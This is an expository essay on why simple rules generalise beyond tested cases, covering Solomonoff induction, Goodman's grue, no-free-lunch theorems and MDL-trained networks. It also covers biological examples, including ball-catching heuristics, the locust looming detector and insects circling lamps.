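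*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* reports Solomonoff's bound for random sources. It applies to the squared differences between his predicted probabilities and those of someone who knows the true source. The expected total of these differences over the whole sequence is limited by the length of the shortest description of that source. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a bound of the same order of magnitude for sequences without any randomness. The main condition, according to Rathmanner and Hutter in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that a computer program could in principle describe the source.

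This argument does not require the later digits to resemble the earlier ones. Suppose the sequence follows one rule for a million digits and then switches to another. A single program can still generate the whole sequence, but it needs an extra clause giving the time of the switch and the new rule. If that clause takes 40 bits, the limit on the number of mistakes goes up by 40. A source that changes in an easily described way is therefore only slightly harder to predict than one that never changes.

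But the bound is less help with a mechanism outside its tuning range than it first appears. It limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so all 40 could come immediately after the switch. Solomonoff's predictor also learns the right answer after every guess and discards the programs that failed, which a thermostat in a new house and a rocket's guidance software don't do. A mechanism that stopped changing when selection ended may repeat its first mistake beyond the range indefinitely. Also, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no program can determine in general which other programs will produce a given sequence.

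### Grue, and the choice of language

Every bit count so far depends on the language in which the rule is written, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much that choice can matter. An object is "grue" if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions give different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

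Whether a rule has an extra clause depends on which words the language treats as basic. In English, "All emeralds are grue" has one, because "grue" means green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. But suppose a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Its speakers would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so for them "All emeralds are green" has the extra clause and takes more bits to state.

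Plus and quus are not quite so symmetrical. Quus loses information because it gives 5 for every large sum, so someone who had only quus could not recover addition by attaching one short clause. They could recover it by using quus to add the digits in each column and carrying as usual, since no column of a written sum involves a number as large as 57. But writing out the whole column procedure takes many more bits than Kripke's "if".

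The standard reply to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem, which applies to universal languages, those in which one can write any program. Given two such languages, one can write an interpreter for the second in the first. Any rule with a description of L bits in the second language then has a description of at most L + c bits in the first, where c is the length of the interpreter. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on the rule.

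A predictor that uses Solomonoff's method but starts with an odd language makes at most c more mistakes in total than the bound for a sensible language allows, where c is the length in bits of an interpreter between the two languages. This guarantee does little to settle which rule to expect beyond a tested range. The plain rule and the rule with an extra clause may differ by 20 bits, while an interpreter can easily take thousands, so changing the language can reverse which rule is shorter. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) cites a related result by Jan Leike that AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's method, is optimal only by a measure that uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

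Anyone who has seen the data can invent a language in which their favourite rule takes a single bit, but this abuse is easy to rule out. Sterkenburg discusses a version in which someone looks at the sample, constructs a complicated curve through all of it, and declares that curve the simplest class. He replies that anyone who does this misunderstands the guarantee, which covers only choices made before the sample came in.

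Goodman's puzzle remains for languages chosen in advance, but when the rule is a physical mechanism, the choice of language is not entirely free. A light sensor behind a green filter responds to green. To respond to grue, a device would also need a calendar and some way of finding out when people first examined each object. Selection works with the available parts, and the number of parts is a kind of description length that depends on which parts are in stock, not on anyone's vocabulary. A workshop full of timers would more often produce devices that change their behaviour on a certain date than a workshop without timers would.

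### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert raised a more general objection in 1996. He proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, no learning method is better than any other on cases it has not seen. For example, the sum output of a full adder has eight possible inputs. If a learner sees the correct answers for six of them, there are four ways to fill in the other two. Whatever the learner predicts will match both answers in one of those four ways, one answer in two of them, and neither answer in the last. On average it gets one of the two answers right, the same as it would by flipping a coin.

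If the four completions are equally likely, neither preferring short rules nor preferring long ones helps. Wolpert's theorem extends this to every yes-or-no problem. In another version, which Goldblum and colleagues quote from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly but a different learner would do perfectly.

Goldblum and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the premise that all problems are equally likely. Almost all possible labellings of a dataset are patternless. No program can shorten more than about one in 500,000 strings of a given length by 20 bits or more. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that there is nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues also prove that, given enough randomly labelled data, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it was fitted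 to.

They then checked whether real data look like that by using trained networks to compress the labels. If a network predicts most labels correctly, one can store the network and a short list of corrections instead of the labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the network, the code to run it and the corrections together took far less space than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels had no pattern.

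They also tested whether networks favour simple patterns. They built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which begins 0, 3, 8, 15. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models with random weights produced repetitive strings of digits much more often than chance would.

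This is a good answer to anyone who cites Wolpert to show that no general method of learning can work, but it is less convincing for cases beyond the tuning range. The compressed photographs all came from the same collections, so the experiment shows that those collections contain patterns, which might not hold outside them. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish between problems that a learner cannot solve and individual cases, from outside the data source, on which a trained model fails. Wolpert's argument also still holds in a conditional form, in which preferring short rules among those that fit the tested cases helps only if short rules tend to describe the world.

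### The weakest rule instead of the shortest

Michael Timothy Bennett accepts that some rules generalise better than others. Bennett (2023), *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues for choosing the weakest rule, the one that rules out least, rather than the shortest. He measures a statement's weakness by counting the statements in the language that include it, and sums up his advice as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

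A short statement isn't necessarily weak. "All things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything. Bennett also constructs a small formal language with six complete statements, each a set of letters. Two hypotheses fit the known cases: the single letter z, which appears in two of the six statements, and the pair j and k, which appear together in four. The pair is weaker because it rules out fewer statements, but someone choosing the shortest hypothesis would take z.

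Bennett proved that if all tasks in the language are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of generalising, and choosing the shortest does not. He then compared the two on binary arithmetic. Each problem had four bits of input and four of output, so a complete table had 16 rows. A program took some of the rows, found the weakest and the shortest logical formulas that fitted them, and used each formula to fill in a hidden bit in all 16. Bennett counted an attempt as a success only if every row was right.

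| Task | Rows seen | Success with the weakest formula | Success with the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With ten or more rows, the weakest formula succeeded at least twice as often. The largest ratio, five to one, comes from multiplication with six rows, where both methods nearly always failed.

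The result is a reason not to treat a rule's length as important in itself. But the setting puts short rules at an important disadvantage, because Bennett's formulas combine eight particular bits with "and", "or" and "not", and cannot express "do the same in the next column", which is what made column addition short. The missing rows were also chosen at random from the same 16, so the experiment tests how well a formula fills gaps, not whether it would extend to longer numbers. And the proof requires all tasks to be equally likely, which is close to the premise that Goldblum and colleagues rejected for data.

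In his 2024 paper, Bennett asks why short rules so often generalise, if length is not the reason. He starts from a language with a separate word for every possible fact, where every rule is one word long and length cannot favour any of them. Practical languages have a limited vocabulary, so only some statements can be short. Bennett argues that a process which favours versatility, such as natural selection, will tend to give short forms to weak statements, because these are useful in more situations. Short rules would then generalise because of how the language came about. If he is right, people have a short word for green and none for grue because creatures with words (or eyes) for green did well across many circumstances. That gives some reassurance about Goodman's puzzle, but only for circumstances like those in which the vocabulary developed.

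### What the world has to be like

The bound at the start of this section holds in any world, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The extra-clause argument gives a reason to expect that the selected mechanism will continue in the same way, but that is the right behavior only if the world continues in the same way too.

Physics gives some reason to think that the simplest rule that fits the cases often holds elsewhere. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that the functions people care about need exponentially fewer parameters than functions in general, because of properties that are common in physics. One is locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is near them. Another is symmetry, as when the same law holds in different places. They also list compositionality, where complex processes consist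 of simpler steps, and probabilities whose logarithms are polynomials, as with the bell curve.

Locality and symmetry can greatly reduce the number of cases a rule has to list. A black-and-white picture of 30 by 30 pixels has about 10²⁷¹ possible versions, so a table with a separate answer for each could never be built. Suppose the task is to mark the outlines of shapes, and whether a pixel lies on an outline depends only on that pixel and its eight neighbours. Because of this locality, the table for each pixel needs only 2⁹ = 512 entries. If the same table works at every position, which is a symmetry, those 512 entries are enough for the whole picture apart from its border. They are also enough for a picture of 60 by 60 pixels, even if no picture of that size was tested.

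Column addition has the same structure, so the way sums are built explains both why the rule is short to describe and why it works on longer numbers.

Lin and colleagues explain why a small network can represent useful functions, but they don't show that the network will be right in new settings. Their work also gives an example of how a rule's length depends on the language used to express it. Here the language is the network's design, and the length is the number of neurons. They prove that a network with only one layer between input and output needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers, or 1,024 neurons for ten numbers. A network with more layers needs far fewer because it can multiply the numbers in pairs.

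The symmetries of physics also don't guarantee that everyday rules will continue to hold. Water contracts as it cools from 90 °C to 10 °C, but below about 4 °C it expands as it cools. The same laws govern the molecules above and below 4 °C, but a short rule about the volume of water needs an extra clause for the colder range, and no test above 10 °C would reveal this.

A person who relies on a simple rule outside its range assumes that the rule doesn't change between the tested cases and the new one. A mathematician can prove this for long sums, but the only way to find out whether a shop gives a discount on the fourth apple is to ask.

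## What happens when selection penalises complexity?

Selection that penalises complexity can produce mechanisms that work far beyond their tuning range, including a few that researchers have proved correct for every input. The extra-clause argument assumes that selection favours short rules. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalise length, though it may have a built-in bias towards simple functions. Several groups of researchers have therefore added a complexity penalty to see what changes. Their results depend on how they measure complexity and how many cases they have.

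### Turning a network into bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one item at a time. In a recurrent network, some connections carry a value over from the previous step, which gives the network a memory. They scored each network by the principle of minimum description length (MDL):

score = |G| + |D:G|

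The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and the second is the number needed to describe the training data using the network. A lower score is better. An item to which the network gave probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to the second term, so an item adds no bits if its probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and infinitely many if it was 0.

The description of a network lists its units, their connections, and the operation each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Passing the sum on unchanged adds no bits, squaring it adds 2, and rounding it down adds 4. Every weight is a fraction, encoded as one bit for the sign, then the numerator and the denominator in binary. Each of these two numbers is preceded by as many 1s as it has binary digits, followed by a 0. Since 2 is 10 in binary and 5 is 101, the weight +2/5 becomes 1 11010 1110101, which is 13 bits.

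Programmers usually train networks by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This does not work for the MDL score, because a small change to a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. They started with 250 populations, called islands, of 500 random networks each. At every step, the program picked two networks from an island, deleted the one with the worse score and added a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a unit or a connection, alter a weight, or change a unit's operation. The search ran for 25,000 generations, and the program occasionally moved a few networks between islands.

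### An evolved adder

In one task, the network received two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time from the right, and had to output each digit of the sum. The search used 100 pairs of numbers no larger than 10. The network it found was 100% accurate on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers, up to about 260. Lan and colleagues also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, three times each. The best reached 74.9%, even though they picked it by its test score. With 400 training pairs, the network found by the search again scored 100%, and the best standard network scored 79.4%. These were small networks trained on little data, so the comparison does not show what larger networks can learn about arithmetic.

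The network evolved from 400 pairs has only three units besides its inputs. One unit adds the two current digits and the carry from the previous step. The second halves this total and rounds it down, which gives the new carry. The output unit subtracts twice the new carry from the total.

| Total of digits and carry | New carry (half the total, rounded down) | Output (total minus twice the new carry) |
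|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

This is the same full adder, written as arithmetic instead of a list of eight rows. The first carry is 0, so the column-by-column argument for the adding machine also proves that this network adds numbers of any length correctly. Lan and colleagues published this proof for the network evolved from 400 pairs. For the one evolved from 100 pairs, they reported only the perfect test score.

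Sums of numbers up to 10 were enough because they use every row of the full adder's table. For example, 3 + 3 has a column with two 1s and an incoming carry. The network also reuses the same units at every step, so it has no last column to overflow, and none of its values exceeds 3. It can also add three numbers if someone connects a third input to the first unit.

### Small weights and short descriptions

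Many programmers penalise complexity more simply, by adding the size of the weights to the error. The L1 penalty sums their absolute values, and the L2 penalty sums their squares. Lan and colleagues compared both with MDL on strings such as aaabbb, which have the same number of a's and b's. The network reads a string and predicts each next character, so it has to count the a's to know when the b's will end.

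| What the search minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Bits per character, training | Bits per character, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Data cost only | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Data cost and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| Data cost and L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Data cost and network size (MDL) | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

When the search minimised only network size, the best network was an empty one that gave three symbols equal probability. When it optimised only the fit to the training strings, it built a large network around accidents of the sample, and that network gave zero probability to characters that later occurred. The MDL network fitted the training strings slightly worse than the L1 and L2 networks, but it was the only one to reach the best possible test score. Loss per character is lower on the test strings because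 they are long and each contains only one character that is hard to predict, the first b. The MDL network's single hidden unit goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. This counter has no limit in theory, but on a real computer it would eventually overflow, as the velocity value in Ariane 5 did.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, investigated why weight penalties miss the exact solution. They took an LSTM, a common recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps, and set its weights by hand so that it counted perfectly. The gates must be almost fully open or shut, or the network gradually loses the count. This requires large weights, and they used 127. The L2 penalty on such a weight is 127², but encoding it as the fraction 127/1 takes only 19 bits.

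They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The longest training string had 21 a's, and the best trained network was correct up to 72. At 73, it predicted the end of the string one b too early. This flawed network scored better than the exact one under L1 and L2, but worse under MDL. Lan and colleagues also varied the weights around the exact network and found that only MDL gave it the best score among these variants. They could explore only a small fraction of the possible networks, so a faulty network with a better score might exist elsewhere.

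Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, included an exact network in the first population of their search. On strings of matched brackets, the network selected under MDL was within 0.1% of the best possible test score. The selected network was 7.5% worse than the best possible under L1, 10.7% worse under L2 and 15.1% worse with no penalty. These three networks had all fitted the training strings more closely than the exact network did. When mutations could change only the weights, the differences were much smaller, and L2 did as well as MDL on the equal-letters task.

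Abudy and colleagues' explanation is that a small weight can still hold a lot of information. A penalty on size is smaller for 0.02234 than for 0.1, but 0.02234 (1117/50,000) takes 57 bits to encode, while 0.1 (1/10) takes 13. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in the digits of one tiny weight. They also ran gradient descent on three tasks, starting from exact networks, and it moved away from those networks with L1, L2 or no penalty. They could not use MDL with gradient descent, so nobody knows how it would compare in this test.

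Weight penalties may work better when weights can take only a fixed set of values. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers networks of this kind that apply the same layers repeatedly. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. Musat proves that, as K grows, the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute the function approaches K/log₂K, after suitable scaling. In these networks, a small total weight therefore means a short description, although training may not find the network with the smallest total. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach. According to Musat, it constructs description-length codes for transformers, the networks behind most language models, and proposes a training objective based on them.

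### When there are too few cases

MDL did not always succeed. Lan and colleagues also tried counting tasks with more letters and tested each network on strings with up to about a thousand more of each letter than any training string. They measured accuracy only at points where the rules determine the next character.

| Strings | MDL, 100 examples | MDL, 500 examples | Best standard network, either size |
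|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many a's and b's | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's | 96.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Equally many a's, b's, c's and d's | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Twice as many b's as a's | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The standard networks' scores overstate how well they performed. The test strings contain about 500 of each letter on average, so a network that never predicted the change from one letter to the next would still score about 99.8%. The MDL network that scored 68.6% did worse than that and clearly failed.

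Lan and colleagues blame the search. A network for four letters needs more units, so there are many more possible mutations at each step. For three letters they have direct evidence, because the network they found with 500 examples also gets a better MDL score on the 100 examples than the network the search chose using those 100.

With too few cases, even a perfect search can choose the wrong network. Suppose the exact network takes Δ more bits to describe than a cruder one, and its better predictions save s bits per case. Then the exact network has the lower score only if there are more than Δ/s cases.

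Abudy and colleagues give the example of strings that mix two kinds of brackets, such as ([]). To predict these exactly, a network has to store the whole sequence of open brackets. Their shortest exact network took 490 bits to describe. With 500 training strings, a 327-bit network had a better MDL score, although it did 2% worse than the best possible score on the test. Its description was 163 bits shorter, and it needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. At that rate, the exact network would have the better MDL score only with more than 9,000 training strings. Lan and colleagues had used 20,000 strings for a similar task in the 2021 experiments. A hand-built exact network did get the better (lower) score there, 147,804 against 148,497, but the search did not find it.

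More cases of the same kind do not help if a wrong rule fits them all and is shorter than the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a learner which picks the shortest rule can predict complete worked solutions perfectly and still fail when it has to solve one of their steps alone. The rule it picked may copy the answer from elsewhere in the text.

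### Evolving parts that recombine

Complexity uses resources in living things too. A bacterium, for example, has to make the proteins that regulate its genes. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues simulated how this kind of burden affects evolution in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017). In their model, a network of genes that influence one another turns a random embryo into an adult with four body parts, such as antennae and front wings. Each part has two useful forms, and the target patterns are eight combinations of these forms.

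The simulation selected for only three of the eight patterns and switched from one to the next every 20,000 generations. It kept mutations that improved fitness in the current environment. After nine million generations, Kouvaris and colleagues froze the connections between genes, started development from 5,000 random embryos and recorded which adults appeared.

Under selection alone, the network mostly produced the three patterns it had evolved on. It rarely produced the other five, and at least one never appeared. Adding either random noise to the targets or a cost on the squares of the connection strengths (L2) made the unseen patterns somewhat more common, but the network still didn't produce all eight. With a cost on the absolute values of the connection strengths (L1), it produced all eight patterns and nothing else.

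With selection alone, the network overfitted, as a high-degree polynomial does on a small sample. At first, it got better at both the selected patterns and the full set of eight. Later it kept improving on the selected patterns while its match to the full set got worse. Noise only delayed this decline. The L2 cost stopped it but brought no further improvement, so the effect was much like stopping evolution at the best moment.

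The three selected patterns contain both real and accidental regularities. The traits within a part go together in all three. Two different parts may happen to match in two patterns and differ in the third, so a connection between them helps slightly more often than it hurts. Selection without a penalty keeps that connection. An L1 penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of connection strength, so it can remove connections that help only a little. An L2 penalty is almost zero for a connection that is already weak. If two parts had varied together in all three patterns, no penalty on connections could have distinguished that coincidence from a real link.

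Evolution cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness. In this model, each connection reduced fitness immediately, and flexibility was a by-product of that penalty. Kouvaris and colleagues then let embryos evolve towards each of the eight targets while the connections stayed fixed. Networks that had evolved with noise or a connection penalty reached the targets faster than those evolved under selection alone, and the L1 networks improved most.

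L1 succeeded on the body patterns because the right network there has no connections between parts, and a penalty on connections favours such a network. It failed on the counting tasks because the exact LSTM needs weights of 127, which a penalty on weight size discourages.

The simulation was also well suited to L1 because its parts were independent by design. The new patterns recombined familiar parts, and nothing suggests that the network could have produced a useful new part. Penalty strengths between about 0.15 and 0.35 worked, but at 0.4 the penalty outweighed the benefit of fitting any pattern. When the target switched as often as every two generations, evolution settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. The model also represents a whole population by a single average genotype, which leaves out competition between lineages.

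### Equations that hold outside the measured interval

With continuous quantities, the simplest mechanism is often a short formula. In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) built a network whose units compute sines, cosines, products and quotients, so a network with few connections is a short equation. They trained it first without a penalty, then with an L1 penalty that pushed most weights to zero. For the last twentieth of training, they fixed those weights at zero and removed the penalty, because L1 also shrinks the weights that the equation needs.

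In the first test, the true formula was y = sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1). The network trained on 10,000 slightly noisy points with both inputs between −1 and 1, and Sahoo and colleagues tested it on points outside that square, out to −2 and 2. It found the formula in all ten runs. An ordinary neural network fitted just as well inside the square but failed outside it. They then tried formulas with four inputs:

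| True formula | Equation network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓(sin(πx₁) + x₂cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²) | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| ⅓((1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄) | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| ½(sin(πx₁) + cos(2x₂sin(πx₁)) + x₂x₃x₄) | 0.23 | 0.86 |

The figures are typical errors outside the training region, and the noise level is 0.01. On the third formula, the equation network fitted the training region well but often learned the wrong equation.

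The method also worked on a simulated pendulum attached to a moving cart. The network learned from two 20-second trials of random movements, one for training and one for choosing among candidate equations. The pendulum stayed mostly near the bottom during these trials. A controller using the resulting equations could usually swing the pendulum up and balance it, whereas one using an ordinary network could swing it round but not balance it.

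These successes depended on the right building blocks. Martius and Lampert (2016) described an earlier version without division in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, and warned that a network cannot extrapolate well if it cannot express the true formula. That version failed outside the square on the formula with a quotient. The 2018 version was also helped by inputs from outside the training region. The program regularly sampled these during training, without their correct answers, and penalised equations that gave very large outputs or negative denominators.

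Sahoo and colleagues also generated eight random formulas. They could not learn two of them satisfactorily, and for most of the eight they could not pick out the right equation by fit and simplicity alone. Having 40 measurements from outside the training region helped, because a wrong equation usually gives large errors there. With those points, they got the best results by ignoring simplicity. They suspect that the number of units is a misleading measure of simplicity, because trigonometric identities let a network represent the same function with more terms.

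## Why do animal reflexes work on things no ancestor met, and when do they misfire?

Many animal reflexes respond to one measurable quantity, such as the angle at which an object appears above the ground. They often work on things no ancestor met because new objects have that quantity too. This is how a dog can catch a frisbee. Reflexes misfire when the quantity no longer accompanies whatever made the response useful, which is probably why moths circle lamps.

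### Catching with one angle

*Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) describes a simple rule that experienced players use to catch a ball, usually without being able to explain it. Psychologists call it the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player watches it, runs, and adjusts speed to keep the angle between the ground and the line from eye to ball (the angle of gaze) constant. The player doesn't have to predict where the ball will land, which would require estimating its speed and launch angle, knowing its mass and air resistance, and allowing for wind and spin.

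Suppose the ball is at height h above the player's eyes and at horizontal distance d. The angle of gaze α then satisfies

tan α = h / d, so d = h / tan α

If the player holds the angle at 45°, where the tangent is 1, the horizontal distance to the ball always equals its height. The ball is 10 metres away when it is 10 metres up, and 2 metres away when it is 2 metres up. As the height shrinks to zero, so does the distance, and the player is there to catch the ball.

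The angle can also change during the flight. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, point out that the player will reach the ball as long as the angle stays between 0° and 90°. It falls to 0° only if the ball drops in front of the player, and to 90° only if the ball passes overhead. Because this argument doesn't depend on gravity, the ball's weight or the shape of its path, it applies equally to a cricket ball, a ball caught by a gust of wind and a frisbee, provided the player can run fast enough.

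While the ball is still rising, the player needs a slightly different rule, which comes from an analysis that the physicist Seville Chapman published in 1968. Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for T seconds has a height of ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it moves horizontally at speed v, it is still v(T − t) from its landing point. For someone standing at that point, dividing the height by the distance leaves

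tan α = gt / 2v

so the tangent rises at a steady rate. The table shows the tangent for a ball that travels at 15 metres per second and lands after 3 seconds, 45 metres away.

| Seconds after launch | Player at 40 m | Player at 45 m | Player at 55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

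For the player at 40 metres, the tangent rises faster and faster, which is a signal to run back. For the player at 55 metres, its rise slows and then it starts to fall, a signal to run in. A player who runs so that the tangent keeps rising at a constant rate will meet the ball.

McLeod and colleagues launched tennis balls from a roof towards six amateur players and analysed 165 successful catches. In 88 of these, the tangent was clearly speeding up or slowing down before the player set off, and in 81 of those 88 the change correctly predicted whether the player would run back or forward. Gigerenzer adds that players are poor at judging where the ball will land and usually catch it while still running. Someone who had calculated the landing point could run straight there and wait.

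Dogs follow a similar rule. For *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004), Dennis Shaffer and his co-authors attached tiny video cameras to the heads of two dogs. The dogs ran so that the frisbee's image moved along a straight line at a constant speed. When the frisbee veered sharply, the dog kept to the line for as long as it apparently could, then settled on a new one. The dogs' wolf ancestors never chased spinning discs that glide and swerve, but the rule uses only the target's direction from the dog's eye, so it applies to a frisbee just as it does to a fleeing rabbit.

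Two dogs are a small sample, and researchers disagree about whether people also keep the image on a straight line. When McLeod and colleagues tested this idea, it predicted which way players would run in only 51 of 88 catches, which is no better than guessing. They also concede that nobody knows why a player takes one path among the many that would keep the angle in range. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a recent review, lists several competing rules and describes a newer approach that models catching as an optimal control problem. The dispute is about which optical quantity people and dogs use, and all these rules work without a theory of how the object flies.

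Catching a moving target by holding a constant angle to it does not require eyesight. Gigerenzer describes hawks that chase flying ducks this way, and bats that do the same with moths by listening to echoes. Ohio State University's *Blind(fold)ed by Science* reports that blindfolded people intercepted a runner in the same way as people who could see. Sailors learn the same rule to avoid collisions. If another boat stays at the same angle as it gets closer, the two are on a collision course and the sailor should turn.

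*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) used simulations to compare angle rules with controllers that predict the landing point. The angle rules worked better with air resistance, which spoiled the predictions if the controller's model left it out, but prediction worked better with rapid random disturbances, such as noise in the player's vision. The paper also describes an automatic search for a rule that turned camera input directly into movement, with a penalty for complicated solutions. In the two-dimensional version of the task, the search found a rule equivalent to Chapman's, so selection with a complexity penalty again produced a mechanism that works on unfamiliar paths.

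Prey can also escape by turning faster than its pursuer can adjust. According to Gigerenzer, a bird of prey can adjust its course about 200 times a second, while a person can do so only about 10 times.

The Sidewinder missile fails in a different way. It holds a constant angle to a point of heat, so pilots can mislead such missiles by dropping burning flares. The missile may then steer correctly, but towards a flare instead of the aircraft.

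### The locust and the spaceship

Locusts have a pair of connected neurons that respond to approaching objects. The lobula giant movement detector (LGMD) collects signals from across the compound eye and passes them to the descending contralateral movement detector (DCMD), which carries them towards the parts of the nervous system that control movement. This pathway triggers jumps and changes of direction in flight, according to Santa Rita, Zhang and Gray (2025), in *Responses of a locust visual interneuron correlate with simple and compound object*. Santer, Rind and Simmons (2012), in *Predator versus Prey*, add that it makes flying locusts start gliding, perhaps as a last-ditch way to dodge a bird. They studied video of wild black kites attacking locusts and estimated the birds' speed at about 10.8 metres per second.

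In 1992, Claire Rind and Peter Simmons recorded from the DCMD neuron in locusts while the animals watched moving discs, computer-generated images and scenes from *Star Wars*. It responded to any rapid movement. Among dark objects moving in a straight line, it responded most strongly to those coming directly towards the eye and least to those going directly away.

A short calculation explains why a neuron that evolved among birds should respond to a spaceship. An object that will hit the eye in t seconds at speed v is at distance vt. If it measures l from its centre to its edge, its image spans an angle θ, where

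tan(θ/2) = l / (vt)

The object's size and speed affect the image only through the ratio l/v, where l is half the object's width and v is its speed. For a bird 20 centimetres across that attacks at 10 metres per second, the ratio is 0.1/10, or 0.01 seconds. For a spaceship 200 metres across that travels at 10 kilometres per second, it is 100/10,000, which is also 0.01 seconds. The two images are therefore the same size when the bird and the spaceship are the same time away from collision.

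| Time before collision | Angle the image spans |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1° |
| 0.1 seconds | 11° |
| 0.05 seconds | 23° |
| 0.02 seconds | 53° |
| 0.01 seconds | 90° |

The image of an object heading straight for an animal's eye hardly grows for most of the approach, then expands very quickly at the end. This pattern, called looming, comes from the geometry of a collision, so every solid object on a direct path produces it.

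The circuit can detect looming without identifying the object. An edge that moves across the eye excites the LGMD and also triggers inhibition that spreads sideways to neighbouring inputs after a short delay. If the edge moves slowly, the inhibition catches up and weakens the response. The edges of an approaching object move faster and get longer, so excitation stays ahead. *Two identified looming detectors in the locust* describes the sideways connections and uses simulations to show how they help the neuron respond more strongly to approaching objects than to passing ones.

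Researchers once disagreed about whether the neuron has a preference for approaching objects. An earlier study, *Is the Locust DCMD A Looming Detector*, compared approaching objects with ones that moved sideways and found no difference in the size of the main response. Rind and Simmons presented their experiments as a re-evaluation, and Santa Rita and colleagues now treat the preference as well established.

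Engineers have copied the circuit for robots, which have to avoid things that locusts never met. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* uses models of the LGMD and of a neighbouring neuron, the LGMD-2, which responds only to dark objects against a brighter background, such as a bird against the sky. A robot that relied on the LGMD-2 alone could miss a pale object approaching in front of a dark wall.

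During the film, the neuron responded as usual to the expanding image, although nothing was approaching the locust. Errors like this probably do little harm in nature, because a needless jump is far less dangerous for a locust than failing to notice a bird.

### Why insects circle lamps

A flying insect has to stay upright, but it cannot always sense the direction of gravity while it accelerates and turns. Throughout the evolution of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest part of the surroundings, even at night. Most flying insects turn their backs towards the brightest region they can see, a reflex called the dorsal light response. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, argue that this reflex traps insects around lamps.

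They made 477 field recordings in Costa Rica with pairs of high-speed cameras, which let them reconstruct flight paths in three dimensions. The recordings covered insects from ten orders, including beetles, flies, wasps and moths. Near a lamp, some insects circled with their backs tilted towards it. Others climbed steeply as they flew away, until they lost all their speed. Insects that flew directly over a lamp often turned upside down and dived to the ground.

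In the laboratory, Fabian and colleagues glued a small frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and tracked it with infrared cameras in a tent two metres across. They scored the direction of tilt from 1 (back directly towards the light) to −1 (directly away). A score near 0 means the tilt has no consistent relation to the light. Common darter dragonflies averaged 0.84 near a lamp and 0.17 in darkness. Another kind of dragonfly and two kinds of moth scored between 0.79 and 0.82 near a lamp.

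Tilting leads to circling because an insect's wings push mainly in the direction of its back. When the insect leans towards a lamp, part of this push points at the lamp and bends its path, as happens when an aircraft banks. If the insect stays at the same height, the radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

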